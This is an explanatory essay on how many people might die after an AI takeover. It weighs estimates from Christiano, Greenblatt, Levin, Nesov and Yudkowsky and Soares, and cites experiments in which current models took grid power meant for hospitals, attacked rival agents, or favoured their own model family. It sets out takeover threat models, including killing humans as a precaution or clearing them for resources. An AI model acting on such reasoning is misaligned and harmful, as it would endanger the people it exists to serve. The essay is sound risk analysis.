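The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the optimistic case in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Christiano guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Most of the gain would come from speed. Building factories as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and keeping the Earth livable might delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

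If sparing people took only a trillionth of an AI's resources, an AI that cared about them even slightly would do it. Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that to avoid harming strangers or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought there were many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that built it. He still put the chance of billions of deaths after an AI takeover at around 50 per cent, mainly because AIs might fight each other or kill people in order to win.

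### A low price is not a reason to pay

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against a cruder version of the argument. Bernard Arnault has about $170 billion. If you take the same fraction of his fortune as Earth receives of the Sun's light, you get $77, yet he won't send $77 to everyone who asks. Whether he gives the money depends much more on whether he wants to than on how rich he is. Even if he gave $77 to causes at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that.

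Yudkowsky and Soares use ants to make the same point in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* Most people could easily afford the sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, but hardly anyone puts any out.

This is a good answer to people who expect AI to ignore the Earth just because space is large. It doesn't refute Christiano's argument, which depends on the AI caring a little about humans. The disagreement is over how likely that is. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

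Yudkowsky also doesn't expect AIs to be content with a few gigawatts each. He argues that an easygoing AI would be worse at hard problems and therefore less profitable, so companies would go on to build more driven ones. If even one of those wanted all the sunlight, humans would not be left enough.

### What an indifferent AI would do to the Earth

The first superintelligence would start on Earth, where the nearest materials are. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might use the oceans to cool its computers and turn much of the planet into space probes. The waste heat alone could kill everyone. If energy use doubled every month, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in a little over a year, by the formula given earlier.

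The AI might burn living things for fuel too. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that the life on a square metre of ground holds about ten times the energy that a square metre of solar collectors gathers in a day. Burning the whole biosphere would then yield only about ten days' worth of solar energy, but an AI with no concern for living things would have no reason to spare it. It might also kill people as a precaution, since a species that has built one superintelligence could build another. A commenter replied that it could instead assign several AI guards to each person, using an amount of energy that isn't large compared with what the person's body uses.

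A Dyson swarm would cause more trouble. Collectors inside the Earth's orbit would circle the Sun faster than the Earth does, so a gap left to let sunlight through wouldn't stay lined up with the planet by itself. The collectors would also give off heat. The physicist Ian Marius Peters calculated that a complete swarm near the Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140°C, according to Business Today's *Kardashev’s Curse?* He also described a partial swarm at about twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would capture 4 per cent of the Sun's energy and warm the Earth by less than 3°C, pv magazine reports.

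An AI with plans for other galaxies might lose very little by giving up 96 per cent of the Sun's output. With the remaining 4 per cent, launching probes towards every galaxy within range would take about six days, instead of the six hours Armstrong and Sandberg estimate with the full output. An AI that cared only about what it could do in the solar system would lose much more.

### Could it profit from keeping people?

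An AI that didn't care about people might still find them useful. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, compares it to a warlord who can either plunder a village once or tax it every year. Write *S* for what the AI gets by taking everything now, *s* for what it can take each year after that from people who have stopped bothering to produce much, and *T* for a yearly tax that leaves them enough to keep working. With δ for how much the AI values next year's gains compared with this year's, taxing is better if

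*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI should tax people if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be more patient than that because it has no natural lifespan. People who could move to a rival AI's territory would do better still. The model also applies to slavery, since a patient owner would feed its slaves and keep them healthy.

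But all of this depends on people producing something the AI wants. Thompson expects that they will, because of comparative advantage, but comparative advantage can't protect people whose land is worth more without them. If an AI collected 40 units a year in tax from a village, and a solar farm on the same land would bring in 50, the AI would gain by clearing the village.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models an AI stronger than any human. The AI takes everything if more resources always help it achieve its goal, but leaves some if it reaches a point where more would be useless. Gans also suggests that an AI might choose not to become so strong. If it could gain power only by building a second AI that specialised in seizing power, it would have good reason not to, because the second AI might take the first one's resources. This protection disappears if the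 AI can strengthen itself directly or build a helper that reliably shares its goals.

### Greenblatt's estimate

If people have little to offer the AI, their survival depends mostly on whether it has some other motive to keep them alive. Ryan Greenblatt estimates the odds of survival in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he calls low-effort and very speculative. He assumes that AIs have acted seriously against their developers' intentions and seized effectively all power, so his figures don't estimate how likely a takeover is.

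He first estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. This agrees with Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay puts about one galaxy in 5 billion out of reach.

The AI might leave humans enough because it cares about them a little, perhaps as a result of its training, or because it expects someone else to reward it. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* argues that a selfish AI could have reason to spare humanity if it thought it might one day meet aliens or their AIs, or might be living in a simulation whose makers were watching. Another motive Greenblatt includes is bargaining with beings the AI could never contact, where each side does what it predicts the other would want. He thinks there is about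 an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive of some kind.

A slight motive would still fail about 20 per cent of the time, in his view, which leaves a chance of

0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.7

that it exists and is enough. He raises this a little because the AI might care a lot, or might not want rapid growth at all. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity. He then adds two other causes of death.

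| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5% | about 25% of people die on average |

The chances of extinction add up to about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects around 35 per cent of people to die, so the expected death toll is

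0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5,

or half of everyone alive.

### When slight concern fails

Impatience is one reason a slight motive might not be enough. Suppose an AI values everything 20 per cent less for each year it has to wait. A month's delay then reduces the value of all it hopes for by about 1.8 per cent, which is 18 million times a billionth. Greenblatt notes that very impatient AIs would also have less interest in taking over and more interest in making deals with people.

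Competition between AIs could put humans in more danger. Suppose two AIs start with equal industry and each doubles it every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with half as much industry as its rival. The delay barely reduces the resources available in the universe, but it puts that AI at a large disadvantage. Even an AI that cared about people might not risk pausing unless both could agree to do so. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

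An AI might also care slightly and never get around to acting on it, as people rarely do with their own very small priorities.

Whether slight concern for humans would be enough also depends on what "slight" means. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. The commenter thinks this AI would slow its expansion to save people. But it would give up at most 8 million stars to save eight billion people. About three galaxies pass out of reach every year, so if each has 100 billion stars, the AI would lose that many in about 14 minutes. An AI willing to give up a billionth of everything within reach could wait five years. The argument that slight concern would be enough therefore works only if that concern grows with the AI's wealth.

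### Two more pessimistic estimates

The same commenter puts the chance that an AI would care "even a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Most of this comes from possible trade with aliens, and only about 1 per cent from the AI's own preferences. The commenter argues that if engineers could make an AI care about people in a way that survived superintelligence, they could probably also have prevented the takeover. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 per cent with this estimate would lower the chance that an AI cared slightly and that this was enough from about 70 per cent to around 10.

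Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, expects that either very few people would die or nearly everyone would. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, so the AI would either lose or have a reason to kill them all. Hospitals, power grids and armies also tend to hold death rates down until they fail, and then deaths soar. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh galaxies against human lives, since today's models often misbehave when they lapse into something more like delusion or malice.

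Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence leaves nobody alive, or only a few people in something like a zoo. He gives an 8 per cent chance that between 1 and 99 per cent of people die, and a 63 per cent chance that fewer than 1 per cent do. From this he calculates an expected death rate of about 89 per cent if AI takes over. That figure seems to leave out takeovers that kill almost nobody, which Greenblatt counts, so their estimates differ less than they appear to.

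No AI has taken over, so none of these numbers is based on data about takeovers. They are most useful for showing which assumptions matter. Greenblatt's result depends mainly on the 85 per cent figure, and both he and the writers who dispute it are guessing.

### Survival, a living Earth and freedom

An AI that spared people might not spare the rest of the Earth, or let people live as they liked.

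| Outcome | What people would have | Cost to the AI, as a share of all it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Bare survival | Food, air and shelter, perhaps on a ruined planet | Less than preserving the Earth |
| A preserved Earth | Oceans, forests and a livable climate | Probably under a billionth |
| Freedom and resources | The means to live as they choose | Depends on what they choose |

Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth of an AI's resources, far less than keeping their bodies alive. An AI that cared just enough to spare that much might copy everyone's mind and let their bodies die. Greenblatt counts people who agree to be copied, or would agree on reflection, as survivors, so his estimate of the odds of survival is too high for unenhanced humans alone.

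If ten billion people kept their bodies and lived as people in rich countries do, they would need only one part in four trillion of the Sun's output. Ord thinks a signal could reach 20 billion galaxies, and a billionth of those would be 20 galaxies, or about 200 stars per person. With that much, people could have almost anything except things like status, which depend on how they compare with others. But whether they could choose how to live would depend on what exactly the AI cared about.

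Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, expects people to live well but never again to decide the future. A mature superintelligence would have no use for human work, so it wouldn't exploit people as farmers exploit chickens. Making sure they were harmless would take a small part of the resources it used to support them. So if it kept people alive at all, it would have little reason to treat them badly. But they wouldn't get a large share of the universe, because that is the one thing an AI would be reluctant to give up.

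The argument holds only if the AI cares about humans roughly as much as people would care about a newly discovered civilisation of intelligent octopuses that they could save while giving up almost nothing. Nesov thinks training on human writing might produce that much concern. He roughly estimates a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 2 per cent chance that humanity gets a significant part of the cosmos, with most of the remaining probability on comfortable disempowerment.

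One commenter objects that this outcome requires the AI to care about people within a narrow range, since people would die out if it cared slightly less and it would share power if it cared slightly more. Another points to how badly humans have treated indigenous peoples and other species. A third answers that people do spend some of their resources on saving endangered species, and that the same fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to save humanity.

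Nesov also counts digital descendants as part of "the future of humanity", and even a new population that the AI recreates from genetic data after everyone now alive has died. An unenhanced person would get nothing from that version of survival.

Exclusion by AI would leave people with nobody to petition, unlike the exclusion by markets and governments that Kulveit and colleagues feared. But unenhanced humans might lose very little materially. One star's hydrogen would last them an extremely long time if their numbers stayed steady. They would lose much more if they wanted to fill the galaxies with their descendants, or wanted a guarantee that the AI would always leave them enough.

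Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI would keep people in comfort. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could care about people slightly and still ruin their lives. It might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of the world. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for ever, or decide that all animals count equally and build a paradise for worms. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that liked humans might likewise alter them. Another page of the supplement says that being valued as historical relics would be horrible too.

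These examples show that slight concern can go wrong in many ways, but they don't show how often it would. An AI that understood people well would know that they didn't want any of this. To avoid these outcomes, though, it would also have to care about what people want, not only about having people around.

### What today's models do

Researchers can't test a superintelligence, but they have given current models small versions of the choice between taking resources and leaving them for humans. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of a model in a game where each had to keep its power supply going for 13 turns. The copies could draw up to 5 units a turn from a shared battery or take 10 from a grid. The instructions included a warning that the grid powered human hospitals and homes. Some of the 11 models almost never used the grid, while others took power from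 it up to 36 times in a game, even when they already had enough to survive. Nearly half of the models took more from the grid when power was scarce.

This fits the fear that AI might harm people even when it would lose little by sparing them. But all 11 models are old, and a model may treat an obvious game differently from real life. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked another agent for its energy in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the instructions called the situation a game. Those percentages match five attacks and one attack in six trials, so they are weak evidence of how often GPT-4o attacks. Four other models in the same test never attacked.

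GPT-4o's choices between hypothetical outcomes were also worrying. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used them to infer how much the model valued each outcome, and found that it ranked its own well-being above that of an average middle-class American. But a model's answers to a questionnaire may be a poor guide to what it would do.

Newer models show something like slight concern for others, although the best measurements are of their concern for other AIs. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, observed five models in seven settings. In one, a model had filled a queue for computing time, and another agent could do no work unless the model gave up part of the queue. Claude Opus 4.8 showed more concern when helping required less sacrifice. The argument that slight concern would be enough depends on this pattern, because it assumes that providing for humans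 would take little of an AI's resources. But Claude Opus 4.8 was readier to comfort other agents than to give up resources for them, and humans would need the resources. It and Gemini 3.1 Pro also favoured models of their own family, which would be a bad sign for humans if it persisted.

Cassel and colleagues caution that they measured only apparent concern, since a model might share for some other reason. Models behave well today partly because training rewards it and people can switch them off. Similarly, Yudkowsky argues that unambitious people's modest lives don't show that they would turn down the universe, because nobody has ever offered it to them.
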